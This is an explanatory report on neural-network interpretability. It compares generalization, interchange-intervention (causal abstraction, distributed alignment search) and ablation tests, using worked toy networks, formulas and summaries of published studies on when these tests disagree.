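# When generalization, causal-abstraction and ablation tests disagree about the same neural network

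## The three tests and what each one varies

A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units arranged in layers. The strengths of the connections between units come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. Anyone with access to a trained network can read every number in it, but this rarely reveals how the network gets its answers. In the field of interpretability, researchers try to explain how trained networks work. One open question is whether a network that does a task well runs a general algorithm or relies on many special-case rules.

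In this report, a general algorithm is a procedure with few steps and few variables that gives the right answer on every input of a stated domain. Column addition is one for whole numbers. A heuristic is a rule that gives or favours the right answer only on a limited class of inputs. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found such heuristics in the language model Llama3-8B. One of its neurons becomes strongly active on subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. On "226 − 68 =", it favours both the right answer, 158, and wrong ones such as 163. Many such rules, each with a small effect, can together give the right number the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and distinguish it from both an algorithm and memorization of sums.

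Whether a network runs column addition or a bag of heuristics matters mostly for inputs that nobody has tried. Success on a few thousand sums is good evidence that a network running column addition will get the others right, but for a network running heuristics it is evidence only about the sums those heuristics cover. Researchers try to tell the two apart by giving the network new inputs, copying internal states from its run on one input into its run on another, and disabling parts of it.

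### Changing the input

A generalization test changes the inputs but not the network. The researcher collects inputs that differ in a stated way from the training inputs, runs the network on them and counts the right answers. What the result shows depends largely on how the inputs differ. Suppose a network has learned to add from sums below 500. Other sums below 500, drawn from the same source as the training data, are in-distribution inputs, and sums above 500 are out-of-distribution. High accuracy on the unseen small sums rules out simple memorization, but it is much weaker evidence about how the network handles the large ones.

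The example for the rest of this section is hierarchical equality, a task from psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. So the answer is yes for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but no for (A, B, C, C). Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine a child who solves the task with shapes and smiling or frowning faces. One hypothesis is that the child has a general procedure that judges each pair and then compares the two judgments. That hypothesis predicts that the child will also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. If the child fails with arrows, then the child learned sameness only within some narrower domain, which the original test did not reveal.

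The same thing happens with benchmarks for AI systems, where researchers easily find inputs that a high-scoring model gets wrong. A generalization test can include only the kinds of novelty that somebody thought of. It also measures only the network's outputs, so it cannot distinguish two networks that produce the same answers in different ways.

### Moving an internal state

The interchange test requires a high-level model and an alignment map. The high-level model is a proposed algorithm, written as a set of variables and the functions that connect them. The alignment map specifies which part of the network's internal state represents each variable.

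A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains the procedure with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers into an intermediate sum, keeps the third number separate, and then adds it to that sum. On (1, 3, 5) the intermediate sum is 4 and the output is 9. On (4, 5, 6) the intermediate sum is 9 and the output is 15. If we run the high-level model on (1, 3, 5) but set the intermediate sum to 9, its value on (4, 5, 6), the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14.

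The researcher then performs the same operation on the network. They pick the hidden unit that supposedly holds the intermediate sum, record its value on (4, 5, 6), then run the network on (1, 3, 5) and overwrite the unit with the recorded value. An output of 14 is fairly strong support for the hypothesis, since 14 is not the ordinary answer to either input.

This operation is an interchange intervention, or activation patching. The input on which the network runs is the base, and the input that supplies the transplanted value is the source. When interventions on the network have all the effects that the matching interventions on the high-level model predict, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. Real networks seldom match perfectly, so researchers report a share instead, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal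 Abstraction*, define it as an expected value over interventions. For a single variable and $n$ equally likely inputs it comes to

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b}\sum_{s}\mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{Z\leftarrow Z(s)}(b)=H_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)\,\big]$$

Here $b$ is the base, $s$ is the source, $N$ is the network, $H$ is the high-level model, $V$ is a variable of $H$, and $Z$ is the part of the network's state that the map assigns to $V$. The bracket equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the score reduces to ordinary accuracy.

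The formula compares only final outputs, so a perfect IIA does not guarantee a causal abstraction, as Erik points out in an Alignment Forum post comparing several tests of this family. A high-level model can contain invented steps that never affect its output, and its score will not drop. For example, if a network's output is constant, any high-level model with the same constant output passes, whatever its internal steps are.

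Finding $Z$ is also a practical problem. Early work matched variables with whole neurons, but trained networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons and to use each neuron for several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show the difficulty in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, using a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its two hidden units hold the two inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes both inputs. The network adds the units, subtracts 1.8 and answers "true" if the result is positive. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping p should turn the answer to "true". If the first hidden unit is assumed to stand for p, swapping it gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is "false", so the test fails. Undoing the rotation, swapping the first coordinate and then rotating again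 gives 0.08, which is "true" as predicted, because the network represents p along a direction that combines both units.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such directions automatically. Its intervention, for one source, is

$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(I-P)\,R\,h(b)+P\,R\,h(s)\big]$$

where $h(b)$ and $h(s)$ are the states of a layer on the base and the source, $R$ is a rotation, and $P$ keeps only the coordinates assigned to the variable. In words: rotate both states, take the variable's subspace from the source and everything else from the base, rotate back, and let the network finish its run from $h'$. The search learns $R$ by gradient descent, adjusting it step by step so that outputs after the swap come closer to what the high-level model predicts. The network itself stays frozen throughout.

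Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied this to a three-layer network that had learned hierarchical equality with random vectors as objects. The network was perfectly accurate, even on vectors that never occurred in training. With maps that assign whole neurons to the two "same or different" variables, the best IIA from an exhaustive search was 0.60, and the neuron-aligned map nearest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. DAS reached 1.00 in the first layer. A rival high-level model, which stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the comparing to the last step, scored only about 0.5 in the same layer. Accuracy could not have distinguished the two models, because both solve the task. However, the scores come from the data used to fit the rotation, and each is the best of three runs. A flexible enough alignment map can also fit almost any algorithm, so how much freedom to allow the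 map is a separate problem.

### Disabling components

Ablation is the counterpart of lesion studies in neuroscience, which examine what a subject can no longer do after damage to a brain region. The researcher overwrites a network component's output during a run and measures how much performance drops. The component might be a neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text) or a whole layer. Exactly what the experiment removes depends on the replacement value.

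Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. It is the easiest method to program, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that these two methods are appealing because they delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If every input is an arithmetic problem, the component can still convey that the problem is arithmetic, but not which numbers it contains. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) briefly notes that mean ablation measures the effect of inserting one average state, while resample ablation inserts many real states in turn and averages their effects.

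Researchers also choose which side of the network to disable. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that someone claims to produce a behaviour. Disabling the circuit and leaving the rest tests whether it is necessary, meaning that the behaviour disappears without it. Disabling everything outside the circuit tests whether it is sufficient, meaning that it can produce the behaviour alone. The second experiment yields a faithfulness score, a measure of how closely the circuit reproduces the behaviour of the full network. The one that Nikankin and colleagues use is

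$$F(c)=\frac{NL(c)-NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M)-NL(\varnothing)}$$

$NL$ is the network's score for the correct answer, divided by the highest score that it gives to any answer. They compute it with only the circuit $c$ working, with the full network $M$ working, and with every component replaced by its mean ($\varnothing$). Their arithmetic circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 over the four operations. They later found the bag of heuristics in this same circuit, so a high faithfulness score can identify the components that compute the answer without showing that those components implement a general algorithm.

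A component can be necessary for an output without being sufficient for it, or the reverse. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching that test these properties. An experimenter tests necessity by running the prompt "The Colosseum is in", inserting a component's state from the prompt "The Louvre is in", and checking whether the model loses the answer "Rome". To test sufficiency, the experimenter runs the Louvre prompt, inserts the component's state from the Colosseum prompt, and checks whether "Rome" appears. If an output requires two components, A and B, spoiling either one breaks it, so each is necessary, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the output back, but spoiling one does nothing because the other still works. An experimenter who patches in only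 one direction will miss components in one of these two cases.

### One network that passes all three

Hierarchical equality over objects with just two possible values, 0 and 1, is small enough to check completely. XNOR is the logical operation that returns 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they differ. The natural algorithm for the task uses it three times:

- B1 = XNOR(A1, A2), which is 1 if the first pair match
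- B2 = XNOR(A3, A4), the same for the second pair
- C = XNOR(B1, B2), which is 1 if the pairs are alike

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a hand-built network of thirteen units that this circuit abstracts. Four units take the inputs x1 to x4. Two hidden units compute x1 − x2 and x2 − x1, with negative results replaced by zero, so that their sum is the distance d1 = |x1 − x2|. Two more do the same for the second pair and give d2. The remaining units combine these into

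$$y=\max\big(0,\;|d_1-d_2|-0.99\,(d_1+d_2)\big)$$

and y = 0 counts as "yes". If both pairs match, y is 0. If neither matches, the expression is −1.98, which becomes 0. If exactly one pair matches, y is 0.01 and the answer is "no".

The network is therefore right on all 16 possible inputs. Nobody trained it, so there is no distinction between training inputs and new ones, but testing all 16 covers the whole domain.

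In the interchange test, the first two hidden units stand for B1. Suppose the base is (0, 0, 1, 0), with B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and the answer "no", and the source is (1, 0, 0, 0), with B1 = 0. The circuit predicts XNOR(0, 0) = 1, so the answer should flip to "yes". In the network, the swap sets d1 to 1 and leaves d2 at 1, so y falls to 0 and the answer flips. There are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of base and source. The answer should flip in the 128 pairs where the source has a different B1 and stay the same in the other 128. The network gives the correct answer for every pair, so its IIA for B1 is 100%. A unit with no effect on anything would still score 50%, because leaving the answer unchanged is correct for half of the pairs. IIA figures around 0.5 on this task, including several from the trained network above, are therefore no better than the score of a unit that does nothing.

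The ablation test fixes B1 at 0, so the circuit computes XNOR(0, B2), the opposite of B2. That output is correct only on the eight inputs whose first pair differ. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, which is chance level, so B1 is necessary.

Zero, mean and resample ablation all give that same 50%, but they distribute the errors differently. Both hidden units are zero when the first pair matches, so zero ablation fixes B1 at 1 rather than 0, and the errors fall on the other eight inputs. Mean ablation sets both units to 0.25, because each equals 1 on a quarter of the inputs. No input produces this state, and the network answers as if the first pair differed. Under resample ablation, the network answers each input correctly about half of the time.

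Resampling over all possible sources also repeats the 256 runs of the interchange test. Those runs score 50% against the original right answers and 100% against the circuit's predictions. Ablating B1 shows that the network needs this state, and a researcher who also has a high-level model can check what the network uses it for.

### Why a pass on one test does not carry over

| Test | What it varies | What it holds fixed | What a pass establishes |
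|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The input | The whole network, with no intervention | Right answers on the new inputs tried |
| Interchange | One part of the internal state, taken from another input | The weights, the base input and the alignment map | The part affects the output as the high-level variable predicts, on the inputs used |
| Ablation of a circuit | Whether the circuit works | The inputs and all components outside the circuit | The behaviour depends on the circuit, given that replacement value |
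| Ablation of everything outside a circuit | Whether the rest of the network works | The inputs and the circuit | The circuit can produce the behaviour without varying input from the rest |

The IIA formula includes pairs whose base and source are identical, so an IIA of exactly 100% implies that the network fully agrees with the high-level model on the inputs used, and that it is fully accurate on them if that model is correct. Apart from this link between the rows, passing a test is not evidence about whatever that test held fixed, and small counterexamples are easy to build.

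When the objects can only be 0 or 1, the right answer to hierarchical equality is "yes" exactly when the number of ones is even. A network whose only hidden state is the total number of ones therefore gets all 16 inputs right. Fixing the total at any value drops accuracy to 50%, so the network also passes the ablation test. But the total does not contain B1, because a total of 2 can come from two matching pairs or from two mismatched ones. Swapping in the total from a source input makes the network give the source's answer. That agrees with the prediction for swapping B1 in only half of the input pairs, so the network fails the interchange test.

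Passing the interchange test does not imply passing the ablation test either. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for a simple class of models. In these models, the effect of patching a component depends on how much its contribution differs between two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends on its contribution on a single input. Neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions. Redundant components are the standard example of this mismatch.

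The last counterexample is the thirteen-unit network. It passed every test on inputs of 0 and 1, and its formula also works for many other numbers, but it fails on (0, 1, 0, 200). Neither pair matches, so the answer should be "yes". The distances are 1 and 200, the expression is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, and the network answers "no". It makes this mistake whenever both pairs differ and one distance is more than 199 times the other. Inputs of 0 and 1 can never meet this condition, so swapping their states cannot reveal the mistake, however many combinations a researcher tries.

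## Networks that pass the interchange test and fail on new inputs

The thirteen-unit network could pass the interchange test perfectly and still fail on (0, 1, 0, 200) because every base and source in that test came from the same 16 inputs. An abstraction's support is the set of inputs on which a researcher checks it. A network can match the algorithm perfectly on the support and behave in any way on other inputs.

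A high IIA can also mislead when the network handles new inputs correctly. If a search procedure such as DAS learns the alignment map, the map may fit only the inputs used in the search, and the explanation may then be wrong for new ones.

### What a check on n inputs leaves open

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* is a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. In the discussion under it, the post's author gives a short argument about support. Number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that the high-level model $H$ is a causal abstraction of the network $N$ on inputs 1 to $n$. Now build a second network, $N^{+}$, by changing only the rule for the final output:

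$$N^{+}(j)=\begin{cases}N(j) & \text{if } j\le n\\ x & \text{if } j\ge n+1\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is any output that does not match $H$'s prediction for input $n+1$. The argument works only if at least one such output exists.

The interchange test overwrites intermediate states but not the base input, which the new rule reads directly. So for every base from 1 to $n$, $N^{+}$ behaves exactly as $N$ does, with or without a swap. $H$ has an IIA of 100% for both networks on these inputs, but it is wrong about $N^{+}$ on input $n+1$.

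Nobody expects training to produce $N^{+}$, but the argument shows that any inference from inputs in the support to new inputs needs an extra assumption, such as that training favours networks that treat similar inputs alike. The post's author finds this unsurprising and thinks interpretability researchers should work harder to identify which assumptions would make their methods reasonable.

The post also criticizes definitions such as the one in *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues. For example, a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, might copy x1 to its output through an intermediate unit and ignore x2. If the only possible inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), a high-level model in which x2 determines the output meets the definition, even under interventions on the intermediate unit. That model fails on (1, 0), where it predicts 0 but the network outputs 1.

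One reader replied that the explanation should just include the condition "x1 = x2". The author agreed that the condition makes the predictions correct, but not that it makes the explanation good, because x2 still does nothing in the network. Changing x1 and x2 separately would expose the mistake, but that means running the network on (1, 0), which is outside the support.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) builds this restriction into its definition of "interchange abstraction", which requires agreement only on states that arise when the network runs on actual inputs. This is a weaker relation than agreement on arbitrary states. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe the practical consequence for experiments on refusal. If changing an internal state changes whether a model refuses a request, the researcher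 may claim this effect only "under tested conditions". The experiment does not show that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions).

### A network that knows ten letters

Suppose a network is trained to classify two letters as the same or different, using only the letters A to J. After training, it has ten hidden units. The first is 1 when both letters are A and 0 otherwise, the second does the same for B, and so on. The network outputs "same" if any of these units is 1. The high-level model has one variable, V, which is 1 when the letters match, and the alignment map assigns all ten units to V.

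The 100 possible inputs give 10,000 combinations of base and source. With (A, B) as the base and (C, C) as the source, the swap switches on the unit for C, and the answer changes to "same" as predicted. The other combinations also match the predictions, so the IIA is 100%.

On the letters K to Z, all ten units stay at 0, so the network answers "different" to every pair, correctly for (K, L) but wrongly for (K, K). If same and different pairs are equally common, its accuracy is 50%. The high-level model gets every pair right, so it generalizes better than the network it is meant to explain.

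A richer high-level model would not have caught the problem. A network for hierarchical equality could have ten units for each pair of letters, each detecting a match for one letter from A to J, and then correctly compare the two results. On A to J, swapping either "same or different" variable would always have the predicted effect. On new letters, the network would treat both pairs as mismatched and so always answer "yes".

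Swaps that involve new letters do reveal the fault in the ten-letter network, and they also show where it is:

| Base | Source | IIA if half of the new pairs match |
|---|---|---|
| Old letters | Old letters | 100% |
| New letters | Old letters | 100% |
| Old letters | New letters | 50% |
| New letters | New letters | 50% |

When the source has old letters, the swap works even on a new base, so the network still uses V correctly. It fails only when it has to compute V from new letters. An ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the failure more easily, but would not have shown where it occurs.

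### Alignment maps that fit only the inputs of the search

A learned map can have many free parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the state at one position in a layer consists of 4,096 numbers, so choosing an eight-dimensional subspace of it means setting 8 × (4,096 − 8) = 32,704 parameters. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how this model calculates with months, weekdays and hours, tried subspaces of that size with 3,584 training pairs. A search with more parameters than examples might find directions that work only for those pairs, so the study set aside another 512 pairs for testing.

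Held-out pairs are the most common safeguard, but how well they work depends on how the researcher splits the data. If the researcher splits the pairs at random, a prompt from a training pair can reappear in a test pair with a different partner. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), which studies arithmetic in text and images, splits the data first and then draws pairs within each part. As long as the parts do not overlap, the test pairs contain no prompt used in the search.

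New pairs can still share the wording and values of the old ones, so a researcher can also hold out templates (the fixed wording around the values). For example, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) repeats its DAS experiments with other prompt templates and units of measurement.

Testing a map on held-out values is stricter than testing it on new pairs of values already used in the search. Suppose DAS searches for V in the ten-letter network using only the letters A to H. It could return a map that includes the units for those eight letters but omits the units for I and J. New pairs made from A to H would all pass. But with (I, I) as the base and (A, B) as the source, the swap leaves the unit for I switched on, and the network answers "same" where the high-level model predicts "different". The network answers (I, I) correctly without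 a swap, so this error comes from the map. On (K, K), the network is wrong even without a swap, so the problem is in the network itself. Checking plain accuracy on new inputs therefore helps to explain a low IIA on them.

A held-out score also needs a baseline, because some predictions come true even without an intervention. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) corrects for this with

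$$\frac{\mathrm{IIA}-B}{1-B}$$

where $B$ is the score with no intervention at all. With $B$ = 0.5, as on hierarchical equality, an IIA of 0.75 becomes 0.5.

A low held-out score can have causes other than overfitting. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carry in multi-digit addition in versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open language model. Simple classifiers could read the carry from the model's internal states. Dalton then used a variant of DAS to learn which part of a state to swap so that only one digit of the answer would change. This worked on one of 64 held-out pairs (1.6%) for an early version and eight (12.5%) for the final one.

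Such figures could come from an overfitted map, a carry that the model stores non-linearly, a swap in the wrong place, or a model that does not use carries in the assumed way. Dalton does not settle which. A high score on the training pairs and a low one on held-out pairs suggests overfitting, while low scores on both suggest that the search never found the variable.

Comparing a subspace swap with a swap of the whole state can expose another distortion. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) re-examined the published scores of CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks. Swapping the subspace that DAS had learned changed the output more than swapping the entire state in 251 of 261 comparisons, typically by a factor of two to three. The same happened in only 112 of 1,740 comparisons for the other methods. Part of the source's state should not normally carry more information about the source than the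 whole state does, so the DAS training objective probably favours directions that have a large effect on the output, whether or not the network relies on them.

All these checks depend on limiting the map's flexibility. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that unrestricted maps can fit an algorithm even to untrained networks.

### Evidence that the two tests usually go together

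Constructed examples cannot tell us how often real language models behave like the ten-letter network. The best evidence that they usually do not comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and took five tasks for which earlier research had proposed at least part of a high-level model. For each task they changed the prompts in two ways that leave the right procedure the same:

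- Indirect object identification (IOI): find the name that occurs only once in a short story about two people. The shifts are Chinese names in place of common American ones, and a reworded prompt.
- PriceTag: decide whether a price lies between two bounds. The shifts are a lira sign in place of a dollar sign, and typos.
- RAVEL: name the country of a city. The shifts are a prompt in another language, and example cities that all come from one country.
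- MMLU: answer multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The shifts are the labels "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on in place of letters, and an extra option that reads "The correct answer is A".
- UnlearnHP: obey an instruction to pretend ignorance of the Harry Potter books when asked which book a passage comes from. The shifts are longer passages and a reworded question.

Huang and colleagues define "out-of-distribution" relative to the inputs on which they located the mechanism rather than the model's training data, which are often inaccessible. They deliberately chose shifts that lower accuracy. The smallest drop was from 97% to 96%, on the longer Harry Potter passages, and the largest was from 98% to 71%, on the reworded IOI prompt.

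Their poster includes an MMLU algebra question about the degree of a field extension. The correct answer is 4, which the model chose when the options were labelled with letters. When they were labelled with words, it chose 6. From cases like this, Huang and colleagues reason that if the model solves a task well, it probably has a systematic procedure for it, and if it uses the same procedure on a new input, its answer is probably right.

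Counterfactual simulation, their main method, checks whether the procedure is at work. For IOI the important variable is the position, first or second, of the name that occurs only once. The method then goes through these steps:

1. Use DAS to find the subspace that holds the position, with pairs of familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Run the model on a new prompt, for example one in which Mary and John are at work and John gives something away. If the model answers "Mary", the position should be "first".
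3. Copy the contents of the subspace into the model's run on a familiar prompt about two other people, and check whether the model now gives the first of their names.
4. Repeat this with many familiar prompts. The share of runs that give the expected name, or the average probability of that name, is the score of the new prompt.

A high score means that the state from the new prompt reliably controls the answer in many contexts, and it predicts that the model's answer to that prompt is correct. Huang and colleagues also tried value probing, which needs less computation. It trains a classifier to read the variable's value from the subspace and uses the classifier's confidence as the score.

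They evaluated these scores with AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen input the model got right has a higher score than a randomly chosen input it got wrong, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The baselines were the model's confidence in its own answer and classifiers trained on internal states that nobody had selected for a causal role. On average, counterfactual simulation improved AUC-ROC by 13.84% over the baselines, and it was the best method on eight of the ten shifts. These are the results for seven of them, each with the best baseline for that shift:

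| Task | Shift | Best baseline | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | Lira sign | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| IOI | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL | Prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL | Examples from one country | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU | Misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP | Longer passages | 0.931 | 0.860 |
| UnlearnHP | Reworded question | 0.739 | 0.772 |

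The gains are large on IOI and PriceTag, whose mechanisms researchers understand best. They are small on MMLU, where the high-level model covers only how the network picks an option, not the algebra or law behind the choice. The gain in the last row is smaller than the standard deviation of the result (0.056). The PriceTag figure is 0.856 when a program extracts the "yes" or "no" from the text, but 0.624 when the score uses the probabilities of the first words.

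The method has no such lead on familiar inputs, where a baseline beats it on PriceTag, MMLU and UnlearnHP. Its advantage appears when the inputs change, as in an extra experiment on RAVEL. Huang and colleagues varied the country of the example cities, and accuracy ranged from 89% with Vietnam to 72% with Suriname. From Vietnam to Suriname, the AUC-ROC of the best confidence score fell from 0.933 to 0.739, while that of counterfactual simulation went from 0.932 to 0.931.

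Huang and colleagues also compared IIA with AUC-ROC across many subspaces, on familiar inputs. Subspaces with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but this relation disappeared when IIA was close to 1, where some early-layer subspaces predicted correctness poorly. The researchers suspect that the model computes the variables in these subspaces easily whether or not its final answer is right.

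### How far this evidence reaches

The study makes its predictions one input at a time, and half of the inputs in every test set are ones the model got wrong. A good AUC-ROC therefore helps identify which answers to trust, but it does not predict whether accuracy on the new prompts will be 96% or 71%. Accuracy fell by 27 points on the reworded prompts even though the IOI mechanism had passed its checks on familiar ones. The results support trusting an answer when the mechanism is demonstrably at work on that input, but not trusting a model on new inputs because its mechanism passed the interchange test on old ones.

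Huang and colleagues began with mechanisms that other researchers had already proposed and tested, and with prompts on which the network does fairly well. Their results therefore provide little evidence about tasks for which nobody has a high-level model, or for which the accepted one is wrong.

The ten-letter network makes an error that the method would miss. On (K, K) the network answers "different", and all ten units are at 0. Copying this state into any other run produces "different", so the wrong answer gets a perfect score. The correct answer to (K, L) gets the same score because the state is the same, and AUC-ROC on new letters is 0.5. Counterfactual simulation can detect a variable that the network has computed weakly or ambiguously, but not one it has computed clearly and wrongly, unless the researcher already knows the right value. The high scores in the table suggest that detectable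 errors were the more common kind on these tasks.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried the same methods on a harder problem. They asked two language models whether candidate programs were correct and tried to predict when the models' yes-or-no answers were right. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, they trained the predictors on programs in one of three languages (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on programs in another. A classifier using the subspace found by DAS beat the model's own confidence by 0.09 in AUC-ROC and the best non-causal method by 0.04.

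The advantage did not hold consistently in the second model, gpt-oss-20b, or when the tasks switched between algorithmic puzzles and practical programming. The methods also ranked differently. Here the gain came from reading the subspace, whereas Huang and colleagues got their best results from transplanting it. In both studies, a causally located variable helped under shift, but the benefit seems to depend heavily on the task and the model.

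Both studies use the interchange test to predict something else, and few studies yet measure how well the swap itself works when the inputs change. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) tests learned abstractions on rotated images and warns that a linear map fitted to upright images may fail badly on rotated ones. It reports the size of the mismatch with the high-level model rather than IIA, so its figures are hard to compare with those of the other studies.

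*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) comes closer. A language model learns a task from examples in the prompt, and the researchers transplant internal states between prompts that show the same operation in different output formats. If the model represented the operation independently of format, the transplant should work every time. It worked in 90% of cases when the formats had a similar structure and in none when they differed, for example when one prompt gave a length as "5" and the other as "five". A researcher who tested only similar formats would have concluded that the model represents the operation abstractly. A single IIA over a mixture of formats would not have exposed the mistake either, because it does not show which inputs an abstraction fails on (*Bucketing the Good Apples*, 2026).

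## When the mapping is flexible enough to fit any algorithm

An alignment map can mislead even when it doesn't overfit to a few prompts. The map translates between the network's state and the variables of the high-level model, and a powerful enough map can compute steps of the algorithm itself. The test then counts those steps as part of the network's computation.

### A pass that the map supplies

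A small circuit in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* shows how this happens. There Geiger and colleagues describe a second way to solve hierarchical equality over 0 and 1, with two internal units:

- D1 = XNOR(A1, A2), which is 1 if the first pair match
- D2 = the final answer, computed in a single step from all four inputs

The circuit outputs D2. Nothing in the circuit takes D1 as input, so changing D1 alone never changes the output. No unit stores B2, the variable for whether the second pair matches.

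The circuit still passes the interchange test for the algorithm that computes B1 and B2 and then compares them. The map that makes it pass is

$$\phi(D_1,D_2)=\big(D_1,\ \mathrm{XNOR}(D_1,D_2)\big)=(B_1,B_2)$$

This example uses the same base, (0, 0, 1, 0), and source, (1, 0, 0, 0), as the one for the thirteen-unit network. The map converts the base's D1 = 1, D2 = 0 to B1 = 1, B2 = 0. The source has B1 = 0, so the swap gives B1 = 0, B2 = 0, which translates back to D1 = 0, D2 = 1. The output flips to "yes", as the algorithm predicts. The output matches the algorithm's prediction for all 256 pairs of base and source, so the IIA is 100%. Swapping D1 without the map gives 50%, the score of a unit that does nothing. The difference comes entirely from the map, which rewrites D2 using a comparison that the circuit never makes.

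No linear map can do this. For a source with B1 = 1, the output should be 1 exactly when D1 and D2 are equal in the base. After a linear swap, the new D2 is a weighted sum of the base's D1 and D2 plus a fixed amount from the source. A threshold on such a sum cannot separate the states (0, 0) and (1, 1) from (0, 1) and (1, 0), because the sums for the first two states add up to the same total as the sums for the other two.

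### The theorem and its assumptions

Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect map exists for a very large class of networks. They start from the DAS intervention and replace the rotation with any bijection $\phi$, meaning any function that pairs each state with exactly one translated state:

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big[(I-P)\,\phi(h(b))+P\,\phi(h(s))\big]$$

Write $h_\ell(x)$ for the state of layer $\ell$ on input $x$, and $g_\ell(h)$ for the answer that the rest of the network gives when it continues from state $h$. The theorem has five assumptions:

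- Countable inputs: someone could list the possible inputs one by one. This is true of text and of digital images.
- Input-injectivity: if $x\neq x'$, then $h_\ell(x)\neq h_\ell(x')$ in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- Output-surjectivity: for every answer $y$ and every layer there is a state $h$ with $g_\ell(h)=y$, and $y$ wins without a tie.
- Matching order: the layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which it computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
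- Matching outputs: $N(x)=H(x)$ for every possible input, because both solve the task.

Under these assumptions, some choice of one bijection per layer makes every swap have the effect that $H$ predicts. Here "any algorithm" means any that has the same outputs as the network, however it computes them.

For a single variable $V$ in a single layer, the proof goes roughly like this:

1. Choose $\phi$ so that every coordinate of $\phi(h(x))$ has a different value for each input. This is possible because there are only countably many inputs and uncountably many real numbers. Any one coordinate now identifies the whole input.
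2. Assign one coordinate to $V$ and swap it. The result is a combination in which one coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base. Together they determine what $H$ predicts, say $y$.
3. If the base and the source differ, no input produces this combination, so $\phi^{-1}$ may send it to any unused state. Choose one from which the network answers $y$. Output-surjectivity guarantees one such state, and small changes to it leave the answer the same, so there are uncountably many to choose from and the supply never runs out.
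4. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the network's own answer is right by the last assumption.

For algorithms with several variables, Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction layer by layer. How the network computes its answers never enters the proof. The network only has to preserve the input and have some state that leads to each answer, and the map does the rest. (The states chosen in step 3 may be ones that the network never reaches by itself, which is a separate problem.)

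Input-injectivity excludes some networks, such as the one from the first section that stores only the total number of ones. In that network, inputs with different values of B1 can share a state. A map must translate identical states identically, so no map, however complex, can give this network an IIA of 100%. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are not excluded in this way. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if rounding is ignored, a randomly initialised transformer has a different state for every input with probability 1.

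### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. To see whether training can find one, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map: those that pick out whole neurons, linear maps, and reversible neural networks, which can be made more powerful by adding layers or widening them.

Their first task was hierarchical equality with random vectors. The network had three layers of 16 units and was more than 99% accurate. They fitted the maps on 1,280,000 swaps and tested them on 10,000 new ones. With linear maps, the IIA of the natural algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the two "same or different" variables are no longer accessible there. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the apparent finding about the variables' location disappeared.

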